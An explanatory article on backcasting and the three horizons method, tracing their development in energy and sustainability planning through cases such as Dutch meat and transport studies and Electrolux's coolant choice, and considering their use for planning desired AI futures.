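# Backcasting and Three Horizons Methods for Planning Toward Desired AI Futures

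## What are backcasting and the three horizons method, and what problem do they address?

Backcasting is a planning method that starts with a desired future and works backward to the steps needed to reach it. The three horizons method maps how a dominant system declines, what might replace it, and which innovations in between help or hinder the change. Both developed mainly in energy and sustainability planning, where the changes people wanted would take decades and ran against existing trends. Researchers and policy groups now apply them to artificial intelligence.

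Backcasting and the three horizons method address the gap between wanting a future and planning for it. Many people can describe an AI future they would like, such as one with excellent, low-cost medical care, widely shared gains and humans still in charge. Far fewer can say which laws, institutions and technologies would have to exist first, who would build them, or in what order. Popular visions of AI seldom help. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of the ways people explore the subject, Avin (2024) describes an imagination that runs to extremes. Either superintelligent machines guided by human interests end disease and ageing, or robotic armies serve a ruthless few or a badly aligned system makes the planet uninhabitable. Avin borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for the way these extremes absorb all the attention. To act, Avin argues,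 people need, among other things, a range of alternatives, points of intervention and a map of the powerful actors. A picture of the end state from which a backcast starts provides none of these by itself.

The gap matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society are broad and practically irreversible, whether or not it matches humans at everything. If society cannot undo a step, it is worth working out the order of steps beforehand, but aiming at the wrong future also does more harm.

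### Four questions about the future

In *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (2007), Jaco Quist, a Dutch researcher who studied what became of backcasting projects years after they ended, distinguishes forecasting, scenario planning and backcasting by the kind of future each considers. Forecasters mostly study likely futures and scenario planners possible ones, while backcasters start from futures that somebody wants. People also easily mistake backcasts for roadmaps.

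| Method | Question | Uncertainty it suits | Agency it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Given what has happened so far, what will probably happen next? | Low | Low |
| Scenarios | Which different futures could plausibly arrive? | High | Low, unless planners add a strategy |
| Roadmap | We share a goal and control most of what it takes: who does what, and when? | Low, or manageable | High |
| Backcast | We want this future: what would have to happen for it to come about? | High | High, in intention |

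The last two columns adapt a classification from *Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016), which plots methods by how uncertain the future is and how much agency, or capacity to decide and act, the method gives people.

An example about electric cars in *Looking backward to the future* (Bendor, Eriksson and Pargman, 2021) illustrates the difference between the first and last rows. A forecaster asks what would follow if electric cars became more common, and looks for consequences in manufacturing, infrastructure and consumer behaviour. A backcaster supposes that people want electric cars to be the main means of transport and asks what needs to happen, which leads to barriers, incentives and levers. Both analysts may use the same facts about batteries, but the forecaster's client learns what to adapt to, while the backcaster's client gets a list of things to do.

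Scenario planners write stories, usually two to four, about futures that differ in structure. The stories help people keep uncertainty in view and question their assumptions, but somebody still has to devise a strategy. A roadmap includes one. The classic example is the semiconductor industry's roadmap, which was based on the premise that computing power would grow exponentially. Companies spent years funding and sharing research based on that premise, which helped make it true. They could do this because the uncertainty was largely under their control. However, a single agreed path leaves little room for conditions nobody foresaw.

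In the remaining corner of the chart, where uncertainty is high and people still want to act, Sharpe and colleagues place scenario exercises that use backcasting to develop a strategy, along with a family of "pathways" methods that includes the three horizons. They complain that many pathways methods are used like roadmaps, because users assume that they understand the causes at work and can lay out a straight line. Backcasting can have the same problem, since an analyst who writes down one chain of steps from 2050 to the present has drawn a roadmap in reverse order without reducing the uncertainty.

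The chart is useful as a vocabulary and should be treated only as that. Four of its five authors worked at the International Futures Forum, a Scottish group that runs three horizons sessions. They draw on their own experience of about 180 uses of the method and say they are not testing whether it works.

### Why energy analysts distrusted forecasts

Backcasting began as a reaction against the way energy planners forecast demand. In the 1960s and early 1970s, planners usually measured past growth and assumed it would continue. In the Pacific Northwest of the United States, electricity demand had grown by 7 percent a year for twenty years, doubling about every decade. The energy consultant Stephen Bessasparis describes what happened next in *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Forecasters assumed the 7 percent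 growth would continue and predicted serious shortages by the 1980s. The Washington Public Power System, a utility, began building five nuclear plants. Then the energy shocks of the mid-1970s broke the trend. The utility completed only one plant, and in July 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion in outstanding bonds. Some customers in the region still pay each month for reactors that never produced any electricity.

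In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared actual US energy use in 2000 with a government summary of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s. Actual use was 105 exajoules, at the very bottom of the forecast range. Forecasters had underestimated how much the economy could respond to the oil embargoes by using energy more efficiently.

The problem lay in what they were modelling, so better data would not have fixed it. Craig and colleagues use a test from Hodges and Dewar for when a model's predictions can deserve high confidence. The situation must be observable, its structure must stay constant both over time and when conditions outside the model vary, and it must provide ample, accurate data. Satellite orbits meet these conditions, but energy demand over several decades fails both requirements for constancy because people keep inventing technologies and changing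 how they live.

The analysts thought that forecasts were inaccurate and also that they steered policy toward the future they described. According to Craig and colleagues, the US Atomic Energy Commission designed its 1962 forecast of rising electricity demand to sell nuclear power plants. The forecast combined historic growth rates with optimistic costs, and utilities, often with government help, then subsidised early orders. The analysts suspected a loop in which a forecast of growth justifies new plants, the plants' owners then need customers, and measures that would reduce demand start to look like a threat to the investment.

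Amory Lovins, the American energy analyst whose work led to backcasting, assumed that future energy demand depends mainly on present policy. If so, every demand forecast contains a guess about what policymakers will do, and it is circular to give those same policymakers the forecast as a fact they must adjust to. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote the 2002 review, makes a milder point on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *EETD energy forecasting* page. He says that all forecasts contain hidden assumptions and value judgements, and that the best forecasters bring them into the open. Backcasting requires this, because backcasters have to name the future they prefer before they can start.

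Critics could fairly say that forecasts shape decisions, whether or not the numbers come true, but the record doesn't show that forecasts generally fulfil themselves. In the Northwest, the forecasts got reactors started, but the demand never came. Computer chips are a much better example of a prediction that came true partly because people acted on it. A forecast of trouble can also turn out wrong because it led people to prevent the trouble.

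AI has revived the old dispute. US electricity planners now expect data centres to drive demand, but an analysis reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts the upper bound for data-centre growth at more than twice the lower bound. When the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter connection requirements on data centres in 2025, the requests in its queue fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Bessasparis recommends that utilities plan across many scenarios and favour investments that make sense in most of them. This is sensible advice for a utility trying to avoid both blackouts and bankruptcy, but it doesn't address how much computing the public wants or for what purposes. A backcaster would begin with those questions.

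### From energy policy to sustainability

The idea of planning from a goal is older than the term "backcasting". In 1967 Erich Jantsch, a theorist of technological forecasting, wrote about normative forecasting, in which planners set a goal for technology and ask what would achieve it. The Apollo programme was planned this way, starting from the goal of landing on the Moon. Quist treats Jantsch's work as a predecessor and dates backcasting to Lovins, who in 1976 and 1977 proposed what he called backwards-looking analysis for electricity planning. Planners would describe one or more desirable futures and then work out which policies could lead to them. Lovins's "soft energy paths" started from a society with low energy demand and renewable supply, while conventional forecasters expected demand to grow steeply and large fossil and nuclear plants to meet it.

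Lovins was also almost alone among forecasters in treating energy use as low as the actual figure for 2000 as plausible. This gives backcasting only limited support, because his was one scenario among dozens and the economy's response to the oil shocks explains much of the low figure, whether or not anybody followed his path. Backcasts are also poorly suited to being scored as predictions, since a backcast describes what could happen if people chose it.

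The Canadian researcher John Robinson gave the method its name in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and turned Lovins's principles into a six-step procedure. Its purpose was to show how feasible different energy futures were and what each would imply socially, environmentally and politically, so that policymakers could compare them. Robinson insisted that the result was not a blueprint. Specialists did this work for governments. According to Wilson, Tansey and Leroy's *Integrated Backcasting*, experts in the early studies described a desirable future and then analysed whether it was feasible.

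During the 1990s, both the subject and the participants changed. Robinson's *Futures under glass* (1990) proposed backcasting for national problems of environment and development, over periods of 20 to 100 years. Robinson also pointed out that backcasting can start from an unwanted future to find out how to avoid it, a use that would appeal to anyone worried about AI. In Sweden, Karl Dreborg argued in 1996 that backcasting suits complex problems that call for major change, where dominant trends are part of the problem, markets do not correct the side effects, and the time horizon is long enough for alternatives to mature. In 2000, two other Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, recommended first comparing the best available forecast with the vision, and backcasting only if present trends are unlikely to lead there, a rule Quist also reports.

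Dreborg's conditions help test whether backcasting is suitable for AI planning. Anyone who thinks AI development is heading somewhere bad will say that most of them hold. The condition of a long time horizon is doubtful, because a method designed to plan over decades may not work for a technology that changes within months.

Participatory backcasting, in which stakeholders or citizens as well as analysts build the vision and the pathway, came from the Netherlands. A pathway is the ordered set of steps, with their preconditions, that links the present to the end state. A Dutch government programme on sustainable technology, which ran from 1993 to 2001, brought a broad range of interested parties into building visions and finding steps toward them. The argument for including these people was partly about fairness, since their interests were at stake, and partly practical, since they had knowledge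 that the analysts lacked and controlled resources that any plan needed to proceed.

### The three horizons, and two tests for both methods

A backcast can leave out much about the present, particularly who benefits from it and will defend it. The three horizons method makes this central. The first horizon (H1) is the dominant system now, the third (H3) is the pattern that may succeed it, and the second (H2) consists of the transitional innovations between them. In road transport, petrol cars are the first horizon, and the third might be a system that burns no oil. Hybrid cars belong to the second, and they could either accustom drivers and factories to electric motors or keep petrol engines on sale for another generation. A group using the method discusses all three patterns at once, on the view that each already exists to some degree. Bill Sharpe and Anthony Hodgson introduced this version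 to foresight work in 2006, and practitioners have since used it on subjects from rural communities to an oil company's research budget.

Two tests apply to both methods. The first is whether they reveal missing steps, conflicts between goals, or decision points, which are moments when a choice opens or closes pathways to the end state. A planning group that works backward should find things that the same people, given the same time, would have missed working forward. The second test is whether anyone makes better decisions as a result. A workshop can pass the first test but fail the second if it produces an excellent list of missing steps that no minister or company executive reads.

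Influence is not enough to pass the second test either. Craig and colleagues count a forecast as successful if, among other things, it influences the perceptions of the public or policymakers. By that standard, the Atomic Energy Commission's sales forecast was fairly successful, and so were the projections that led to the start of five reactors in Washington.

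## How is a backcast carried out, step by step?

Researchers use the word "backcasting" for quite different procedures. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, found 753 papers from 1973 to 2022 with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and concluded that calling a study "backcasting" is not very informative. Two procedures illustrate the range. Robinson wrote one in 1990 for policy analysts. Quist and Philip Vergragt published the other in 2006 for projects in which companies, officials and public interest groups take part.

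### Robinson's procedure for analysts

The horizon in Robinson's procedure, 20 to 100 years, has to be long because planners can do little about a country's power stations, roads and vehicles in five years, whereas over forty or fifty years the owners will replace most of them anyway. Quist lists six steps. Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, list seven, because they include a separate step for working out what implementation would require. In their version, the analysts:

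1. Set the objectives. They decide what the study is for, which area, period and subject it covers, and how many scenarios to write.
2. Turn the objectives into goals and constraints, with numerical targets where possible.
3. Describe the present system, including what it produces and consumes and what drives its growth.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, which are the things the plan does not try to control, such as population, economic growth and fuel prices.
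5. Build the scenario. They describe the end point and some points along the way, and revise the description until its parts are consistent.
6. Work out what implementation requires: how people and institutions would have to behave differently, and which policies could bring that about.
7. Analyse the social, economic and environmental impacts and compare the results with the targets. If they don't match, the analysts go back and change the goals, the exogenous variables or the scenario.

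Analysts usually have to repeat these steps, because a first draft tends to contain physical inconsistencies or cause harm elsewhere. They end up with a scenario, a judgement about its feasibility and an account of the policies it would require. In Robinson's 1982 energy version, the central step was to model the whole economy of the final year and then work out how much energy it would use.

Geurs and van Wee used the procedure for the Dutch part of an OECD study of sustainable transport. The objective was a transport system that did not endanger public health or ecosystems. The targets for 2030 were to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 80 percent from their 1990 level, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds and fine particles by 90 percent. In the present system, carbon dioxide emissions were rising, by about 30 percent during the 1990s. As exogenous variables, they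 assumed that the economy would grow by 2 to 2.5 percent a year and that the population would be 14 percent larger in 2030 than in 1990. They concluded that the country could meet the targets only with much faster technological development, stringent changes in behaviour and changes in economic structure at an international level.

The OECD project's targets were purely environmental, and it considered social and economic effects only in the impact analysis. Robinson's procedure allows this because it does not specify who sets the goals or how.

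Geurs and van Wee make a different criticism, that Robinson's procedure, like most backcasting studies up to then, included little about when things have to happen between the starting year and the target year. They estimate that it takes at least 15 to 30 years to renew a country's whole stock of road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft. To meet a 2030 target, operators would have to buy only clean models from some point between 2000 and 2015. This is the latest start date, by which a step must begin for the end state to be reached on time. The paper came out in 2004, so the date had already passed for the slowest fleets. Analysts who described 2030 in detail but didn't calculate start dates could easily miss this.

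### The five-step framework for groups

Robinson did not design his procedure to involve stakeholders. To develop a framework that did, Quist compared four approaches. These were Robinson's, two from projects that began in the Netherlands, and The Natural Step, a Swedish approach for companies that defines the end state by principles. Quist grouped the steps from all four under five headings.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
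|---|---|---|
| Strategic problem orientation | Knowledge of the present system and of who has a stake in it | An agreed problem, goals and basic assumptions |
| Develop future vision | The goals, and participants' ideas from workshops or interviews | A description of the desired future |
| Backcasting analysis | The vision | The changes that the vision would require |
| Elaborate the alternative and define a follow-up agenda | The vision and the changes, with studies of cost, environmental effects and consumer acceptance | A more detailed alternative, and actions for particular groups |
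| Embed the results and stimulate follow-up | The agenda, and participants' commitment to it | Research, products and policies that continue after the study |

A project on meat illustrates these steps. It involved 30 researchers and nine institutes, and was part of Sustainable Technology Development, the Dutch government programme that introduced participatory backcasting. *Backcasting for sustainable futures and system innovations* (Quist, 2007), a set of lecture slides, describes the project. In the problem orientation, meat came up as one of the main environmental problems in the food system, along with pesticides, energy use and greenhouse growing. The vision was that by 2040 new foods made from plants or microbes would replace 40 percent of meat.

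For the backcasting analysis, the team sorted the necessary changes into cultural, structural and technological ones. Consumers would have to accept the new foods and give meat a different place in their diet. The livestock and meat sector would have to shrink while a new protein sector grew. Researchers would have to develop new ingredients and ways of processing them. The team then worked out seven options, using sources such as peas, lucerne, algae and fungi. It estimated that their environmental impact would be 10 to 30 times lower than that of pork in 1995, that they would cost less to produce than meat, and that the meat sector would lose a moderate number of jobs. The resulting agenda included consumer research, product development and legislation. Some new research and products followed.

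Real projects are less orderly than the steps in the table. Quist treats the steps as five jobs that must be done properly, in whatever order and as often as necessary. The organisers of SusHouse, a European project on sustainable households, expected to do all the backcasting in a single workshop but ended up doing it during much of the project. In the three Dutch studies Quist evaluated, the organisers also worked on participants' commitment throughout, though more so toward the end. They could hardly have left this work until the end, because a company that first hears about the plan at the last meeting has little reason to fund it.

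The framework includes four groups of tools, for participation, design, analysis and project management, but Quist does not prescribe particular ones. Organisers can also make three kinds of demands on a project: normative demands about what the future must achieve, process demands about things like who takes part and how openly, and knowledge demands about the quality of the results. Organisers sometimes settle the normative demands before participants arrive. In the Dutch programme, officials at the participating ministries and some leading companies had already approved a horizon of 40 years and a twentyfold environmental improvement. Workshop participants could discuss how to reach that target but had not chosen it.

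### Where "factor 20" comes from

Quist credits the twentyfold target to Weaver and colleagues, who wrote an account of the programme in 2000, and derives it from a formula known as IPAT:

Impact (I) = Population (P) × Affluence, or wealth per head (A) × Impact per unit of wealth (T, for technology)

Suppose that by 2050 the world's population doubles and wealth per person grows fivefold, making total wealth ten times what it was. If the total environmental burden must fall by half, then 2 × 5 × T = ½, where T is the burden per unit of wealth relative to its starting level. T must therefore be 1/20, so each unit of wealth may cause only a twentieth of the burden it used to.

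Over 50 years, this requires the wealth produced per unit of damage to rise by about 6.2 percent a year. Slower improvement falls surprisingly far short because the differences compound.

| Yearly improvement | Improvement after 50 years | Total burden after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7 times | 3.7 times the original |
| 4.7% | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 6.2% | 20 times | Half the original |

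An economy that improved by 2 percent a year would still have nearly four times its original environmental burden after 50 years, and it would need about 150 years to reach factor 20. If improvement stayed at 2 percent a year for the first 20 years, it would have to average about 9 percent a year for the next 30 to reach factor 20 on time.

Quist notes that researchers disagree about which factor is right and how to measure it. If wealth per head only tripled, the target would be factor 12, or 5.1 percent a year over 50 years. Other researchers have proposed factor 4, which would allow wealth to double while the burden halved, and would require 2.8 percent a year over the same period. A rate of 2 percent a year is too slow under all of these assumptions, so planners can reject it without settling the dispute.

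Fifty improvements of 6.2 percent would be enough arithmetically, so the case for a different system depends on a further argument, that existing technologies tend to run into limits. An engine that already turns a quarter of its fuel's energy into motion can become at most four times as efficient. Further gains have to come from different fuels, different vehicles or less driving. Quist therefore argues that improvements of 10 to 20 times require changes in culture, organisations and institutions as well as technology.

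The calculation does not determine which changes to make. In the meat project, for example, the new foods had an estimated impact 10 to 30 times lower than pork, so some fell short of a factor of 20 and others exceeded it. But they were to replace only 40 percent of meat. If all meat had the same impact as pork, this would cut the total impact of producing the same amount of food by 36 to 39 percent, an improvement by a factor of about 1.6. Even foods with no impact would achieve only a factor of 1.7, since the other 60 percent would still be meat. To reach factor 20, the country would have to replace much more of the meat, produce the rest far more cleanly, or make larger cuts elsewhere.

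IPAT doesn't help choose between these, and it doesn't divide the effort between food and transport or between rich and poor countries. It also assumes the fivefold growth in wealth, although some people would rather have less growth and an easier target.

### When does a problem need a backcast?

Factor 20 also illustrates a check that analysts can make before they start. In a procedure that Mattias Höjer and colleagues developed in Sweden, analysts set a goal and then ask whether society could reach it without structural change. Kishita and colleagues explain that if it could, ordinary planning is the right tool.

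Dreborg's conditions make the check more thorough, because most of them rule out a simpler approach. If the problem weren't complex and persistent, somebody could probably fix it directly. If it didn't call for major change, modest reforms would be enough. If planners liked the dominant trends, they would only have to help them along. If markets could deal with the side effects, setting the right prices might be enough. The remaining condition, a long horizon, gives radical alternatives time to mature.

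Dutch transport policy shows when ordinary planning is not enough. According to Geurs and van Wee, nitrogen oxide emissions from transport fell by 24 percent between 1990 and 2000, even though traffic grew, because the European Union tightened its emission standards. That reduction did not require anyone to imagine a new transport system. But the national target was a 75 percent cut from the 1986 level by 2010, and standards alone were leaving the country far short of it. Carbon dioxide emissions were rising with traffic. More of Dreborg's conditions applied to more ambitious targets.

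*Transition Scenarios via Backcasting* quotes Dreborg's view that backcasting should "rather be seen as a general approach than as a method". He drew on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. Forecasters work in the context of justification, building causal models and defending the results, while Dreborg placed backcasting mainly in the context of discovery. He thought that people's sense of what is possible or reasonable can be a major obstacle to change, so images of the future should widen the range of solutions they consider. On this view, a strict procedure could do harm. Geurs and van Wee likewise warn that very complex theoretical models may leave less room for imagination and intuition.

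This is a good defence of loose methods for creating a vision, but it works less well for the pathway. When analysts conclude that a country can meet a target only if behaviour changes, or that a policy must start by a certain year, they are making claims that could be wrong. Such claims belong in the context of justification, where readers are entitled to ask how the analysts know.

New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) tells officials to explore a range of futures separately before backcasting, because backcasting does not support divergent or creative thinking. DPMC and Dreborg disagree on this partly because they define the term differently. DPMC uses "backcasting" for the workshop in which people start from a future they have already chosen and work out the actions, while Dreborg also includes imagining the future. The workshop alone is therefore unlikely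 to produce the new ideas Dreborg hoped for.

### The backward step has few rules

Quist found that the backward step, which gives backcasting its name, was the least developed. Robinson's procedure and The Natural Step have no separate backward step; in both, "backcasting" refers to the whole approach. The two projects that began in the Netherlands do have one, but their descriptions of the approach include no methods for it. In the three studies Quist evaluated, the teams often carried out the step intuitively but used more formal methods for analysis.

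Some teams may not work backward at all. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, note that whether people work back from the future or start from the present with the end in mind depends on the details of the method. In their own project on the region around Vancouver, participants made choices based on their values, and a computer model projected the resulting pathways. If participants disliked the trade-offs, they could change their choices and try again. This is a sensible way to explore the future, but it is closer to trial and error than to reasoning backward.

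The scenario researcher Kasper Kok suggests choosing a vision, listing obstacles and opportunities, and then defining milestones and interim objectives. Other researchers recommend looking for signposts, which are recognisable future events that would signal a significant change. Quist's later versions use a "what-how-who" analysis, in which participants ask what has to change, how, and who would do it. These prompts are useful, but people can answer all of them and still not have a pathway. In the meat project, the analysis produced a list of cultural, structural and technological changes without putting them in order. Much of the plan depends on whether consumers accept the new foods before companies invest in them, or companies have to invest first so that there is something worth accepting.

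Backcasting lacks rules for deciding what must come immediately before a given state and for separating necessary steps from those that are only one way of getting there. For example, better taste, lower prices or a tax on meat might each help replace 40 percent of meat, but a team that writes down only the tax can make it look like a necessary step. There is also no standard way to estimate how long each step takes, decide when the chain is close enough to the present, or judge between different pathways that two teams develop from the same vision.

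Project engineers do have a rule for working backward, which comes from the critical path method of the late 1950s. A planner takes the date by which the next dependent task has to start and subtracts the time the current task takes. Repeating this back to the present gives a latest start date for every task. The rule works because the planner has a full list of tasks, knows which depend on which, and can estimate how long each will take. Backcasters usually have to discover all of this, and over forty years much of it will change. So they can use the subtraction only for the few steps whose duration they know something about, as in the vehicle fleet example.

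Some of the method's developers do not regard the backward step as the main point. Quist calls looking backward a helpful metaphor for getting people to think outside their usual framework, but does not consider it distinctive enough to separate backcasting from other methods that start with a vision. Kishita and colleagues emphasise that the future must fulfil a goal that requires structural change. They classify four of their five example studies as goal-oriented, meaning those studies focus on what the future would look like rather than how to get there. The exception is a simulation of how Japan could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 80 percent by 2050.

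Without rules, the quality of a pathway depends heavily on the participants and the facilitator. Kishita and colleagues say that researchers haven't yet written down much of what experienced facilitators know. DPMC also warns that people can be too optimistic even when they work backward. A participant who underestimates how long a law takes to pass will make the same mistake whether they plan forward or backward.

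The earliest steps of the pathway are easier to improve. Wilson and colleagues found that backcasts often had only a weak link to current policy, and proposed using value-focused thinking, a technique from decision analysis. Policymakers first state what they want to achieve and separate the ends from the means. They then devise several policies and compare how well each serves the ends. This gives a group a structured way to choose among measures it could adopt now and makes the trade-offs explicit. However, decision analysts typically use such techniques for decisions spanning less than five years, while backcasts often extend more than thirty.

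## Should the goal be a detailed picture or a set of principles?

Planners choose every step in a backcast because it leads toward the end state, so a badly chosen end state spoils the whole plan. They can describe the end state as a detailed picture, as the Dutch meat project did with its new foods for 2040. Or they can list conditions that any acceptable future must meet and leave open what people will eat. Researchers call the second approach backcasting from principles.

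A detailed picture and a set of principles differ in degree. The Dutch transport targets fixed a number and a year but left the mix of cars, trains and ships open. The principles described below are even looser, since most contain no numbers.

### What is wrong with a picture?

Large groups find it easier to agree on what to avoid than on the details of a distant future. The Canadian branch of The Natural Step, the Swedish organisation whose approach Quist compared with Robinson's, argues in *Backcasting* that getting many people to agree on one scenario is often nearly impossible. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of ideas about life after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), notes that nearly all value systems count extinction and mass suffering as disasters, while people disagree widely about what a flourishing world would contain.

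A detailed picture can also become outdated because it ties the plan to the technology of the day. A group that met in 2015 to picture a good AI future would probably have focused on driverless cars and household robots and said little about programs that write essays and software. Its plan would then have included road sensors and robot safety standards, which might be useful but wouldn't address most of what happened.

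The Alliance for Strategic Sustainable Development's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development* describes two further problems raised by the scientists who developed The Natural Step's method. It is hard to know whether a scenario is sustainable, and hard to compare plans that aim at different scenarios. If one town pictures electric buses and another pictures fewer journeys, neither picture includes a standard for judging both.

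Still, pictures have uses that a list of conditions lacks. Geurs and van Wee could work out when operators had to start buying clean vehicles only because they assumed that the Netherlands would still have fleets of vehicles in 2030. A vivid picture can also keep people working on a problem when thinking about catastrophe would otherwise paralyse them, which is one reason *Mapping Positive Visions* gives for having visions.

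### The four system conditions

Holmberg and Robèrt, in *Backcasting* (2000), proposed planning from a set of principles that do not overlap and are general enough to help businesses and different sectors of society coordinate. The Natural Step calls its principles system conditions. In a sustainable society:

1. Substances from the Earth's crust, such as fossil carbon and metals, do not keep building up in nature.
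2. Substances that society produces, such as CFCs and nitrogen compounds, do not keep building up in nature.
3. People do not keep degrading nature by physical means, such as overfishing or clearing forests on a large scale.
4. People do not live under conditions that systematically undermine their capacity to meet their needs, for instance because others abuse political or economic power.

*Analyzing the Concept of Planetary Boundaries from a Strategic Sustainability Perspective* (Robèrt, Broman and Basile, 2013) explains where these principles came from. Their developers asked which basic mechanisms cause human activity to set off the damage that would eventually destroy society and the natural world it depends on. They looked for causes as far upstream as possible, because thousands of separate harms might come from a few errors in how society is designed. Then they put a "not" in front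 of each mechanism. The resulting principles rule out some futures and leave planners free to choose among the rest.

The conditions allow mining and manufacturing as long as the resulting substances do not accumulate, which can still be very demanding. Carbon does not disappear when fossil fuels are burned, so Robèrt and colleagues conclude that society can meet the condition on crustal substances only by ending fossil fuel use or by putting as much carbon back into storage as it releases. This conclusion does not depend on agreeing on a safe level of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

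The developers also set five requirements for the principles themselves.

| Requirement | Meaning | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | No acceptable future could break the principle | The plan rules out good options and people argue about inessentials |
| Sufficient | Together, the principles cover every aspect of the goal | A plan can comply and still fail |
| General | Everyone with a stake can make sense of them | Different sectors cannot use them to cooperate |
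| Concrete | They guide decisions and help solve problems | People agree and then carry on as before |
| Distinct | They do not overlap | People misunderstand them, and it is hard to design indicators |

Meeting one requirement can make it harder to meet another. Adding principles makes a set more likely to be sufficient, but also more likely to include something unnecessary. A principle that makes sense to a farmer, a bank and a chemical company is usually less concrete than a rule written for one of them.

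The system conditions are fairly distinct, although one problem often falls under several. Robèrt and colleagues link climate change to both the build-up of fossil carbon and the physical destruction of forests. These are separate causes that need separate remedies, so the conditions don't really overlap here. Phosphorus is a harder case. They place it under the condition on crustal substances because it pollutes the sea, and under physical degradation because mining uses up an ore that future generations will need. The second placement requires them to stretch "degradation by physical means" to cover running out of a resource.

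### From principles to steps

The Natural Step's procedure has four stages, which it labels A to D:

- **A.** Participants discuss the subject and agree on a vision of success that lies within the principles.
- **B.** They examine the present, listing where current practice conflicts with the vision and what assets they have for dealing with it.
- **C.** They brainstorm solutions and judge them only against the vision. For the moment, they ignore limits such as today's budget, energy supply or infrastructure.
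- **D.** They decide which solutions to pursue first.

The last stage relies on three questions, which The Natural Step's *3 Strategic Prioritization Questions* sets out for organisations. Does the action move toward the vision? Is it a flexible platform that later steps can build on? Will it bring an adequate financial, political or social return? A company has to ask all three together, because it may pick easy savings that don't advance the vision if it considers only returns, or run out of money before reaching the vision if it considers only direction.

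The developers compare backcasting from principles to chess. A good player looks for moves that keep good continuations available, without deciding at the start where every piece will end up. Checkmate has almost countless forms, but they all satisfy the same definition. Backcasting from a scenario is more like doing a jigsaw puzzle when everyone has seen the picture on the box.

The chess comparison also explains why this version of backcasting has no separate backward step. Participants choose steps from where they are and use the question about flexible platforms to avoid dead ends, rather than building a chain of events from the end state back to the present. This suits a future that nobody can describe, but it gives no latest start dates, because planners calculate those by working backward along such a chain.

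### How Electrolux chose a coolant

Robèrt and colleagues describe how Electrolux, the household appliance manufacturer, used the method when it had to replace the ozone-depleting CFCs in its refrigerators. The industry's standard replacement was HCFCs, a related group of chemicals.

| Coolant | Does it fit the principles? | Is it a flexible platform? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCFCs | Less harmful to ozone than CFCs, but they persist in nature | No: moving on to hydrocarbons later would cost a great deal | Poor in the long run, because the company would have to pay for a second expensive change |
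| R134a | Harmless to ozone, but it breaks down slowly and is a greenhouse gas | Yes: the later move to hydrocarbons would be much cheaper | Good: it met customers' wishes and likely new laws |
| Hydrocarbons | Yes | It was the destination | Too risky at the time, because they are explosive and the technology was not ready |

Electrolux chose R134a as a temporary measure and adapted its production lines with the next change in mind. It later introduced refrigerators that use hydrocarbons. A manager who asked only which coolant was less harmful than CFCs could easily have chosen HCFCs. The condition on manufactured substances ruled out HCFCs as a lasting solution, even though nobody knew exactly what concentration would be safe.

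In 2006 Leif Johansson, a former chief executive, said that it had taken the company ten years to realise how much money it had saved and earned by using the framework. This favourable account comes from people who developed the method and a manager who used it, and it doesn't compare the company with a manufacturer that used another method. Still, it shows that a principle without a number can change a purchasing decision. Applying the principle also required knowledge of the chemistry, the cost of conversion and the risk of explosion, which Electrolux's engineers already had.

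The Canadian resort town of Whistler used the same reasoning on a proposed gas pipeline. The utility had sized it for 50 years of projected energy use, and natural gas contains less carbon per unit of energy than the propane it would replace. But the town would have put $50 million into a system it meant to stop using. It chose a smaller pipeline instead, which freed money for geothermal energy and district heating. Robèrt and colleagues report that business groups, environmentalists and political parties in Whistler began with strongly conflicting opinions but reached consensus on a vision stated as principles. This supports the claim that principles are easier to agree on than detailed pictures, though the evidence again comes from the method's developers.

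### The social condition had to be rewritten

The fourth system condition turned out to be much weaker than the other three. *Exploring the possibility of a systematic and generic approach to social sustainability* (Missimer, Robèrt and colleagues, 2010) found that the social side of the framework lacked robustness. The phrase "capacity to meet their needs" covers almost everything that matters to people, so it did little to help users identify what was going wrong.

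Missimer's later doctoral thesis, *Social Sustainability within the Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development*, applied the original method of derivation to society. It identified what a social system needs to last: trust, common meaning, diversity, and the capacities to learn and to organise itself. It then looked for the mechanisms that destroy these things and wrote principles that rule them out. In the revised version, people face no structural obstacles to health, influence, competence, impartiality or meaning-making. The Natural Step's German branch gives examples of these obstacles in its *sustainability principles*, such as dangerous working conditions as an obstacle to health, suppressed speech as an obstacle to influence, and discrimination as an obstacle to impartiality.

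Missimer presented the five principles as a hypothesis and evaluated them by holding workshops and interviews with practitioners and by using them to analyse ISO 26000, an international standard on social responsibility. The principles were useful and workable in both evaluations, but neither could show that five is the right number or that no principle is missing.

The difference between the ecological and social conditions matters a great deal for AI. According to the German branch, the causes of ecological damage on its list have stayed fairly stable for 25 years, and the first two conditions rest on the fact that matter doesn't vanish. No comparable law sets a limit on how much power a society can concentrate before it breaks down. Most of what people want from an AI future concerns power, work, safety and dignity, so principles for AI will resemble the social conditions, which the framework's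 developers had to rebuild. Holmén (2020), in *Navigating Sustainability Transformations*, later developed a version in which participants negotiate the guiding principles together, which raises the question of who should take part.

### Viatopia and keeping options open

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, has proposed a goal for AI that resembles backcasting from principles. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines viatopia, which means "by way of this place", as an intermediate stage from which a society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Similarly, lost hikers can tell that it would help to climb to higher ground and look around, even if they don't know where they should end up.

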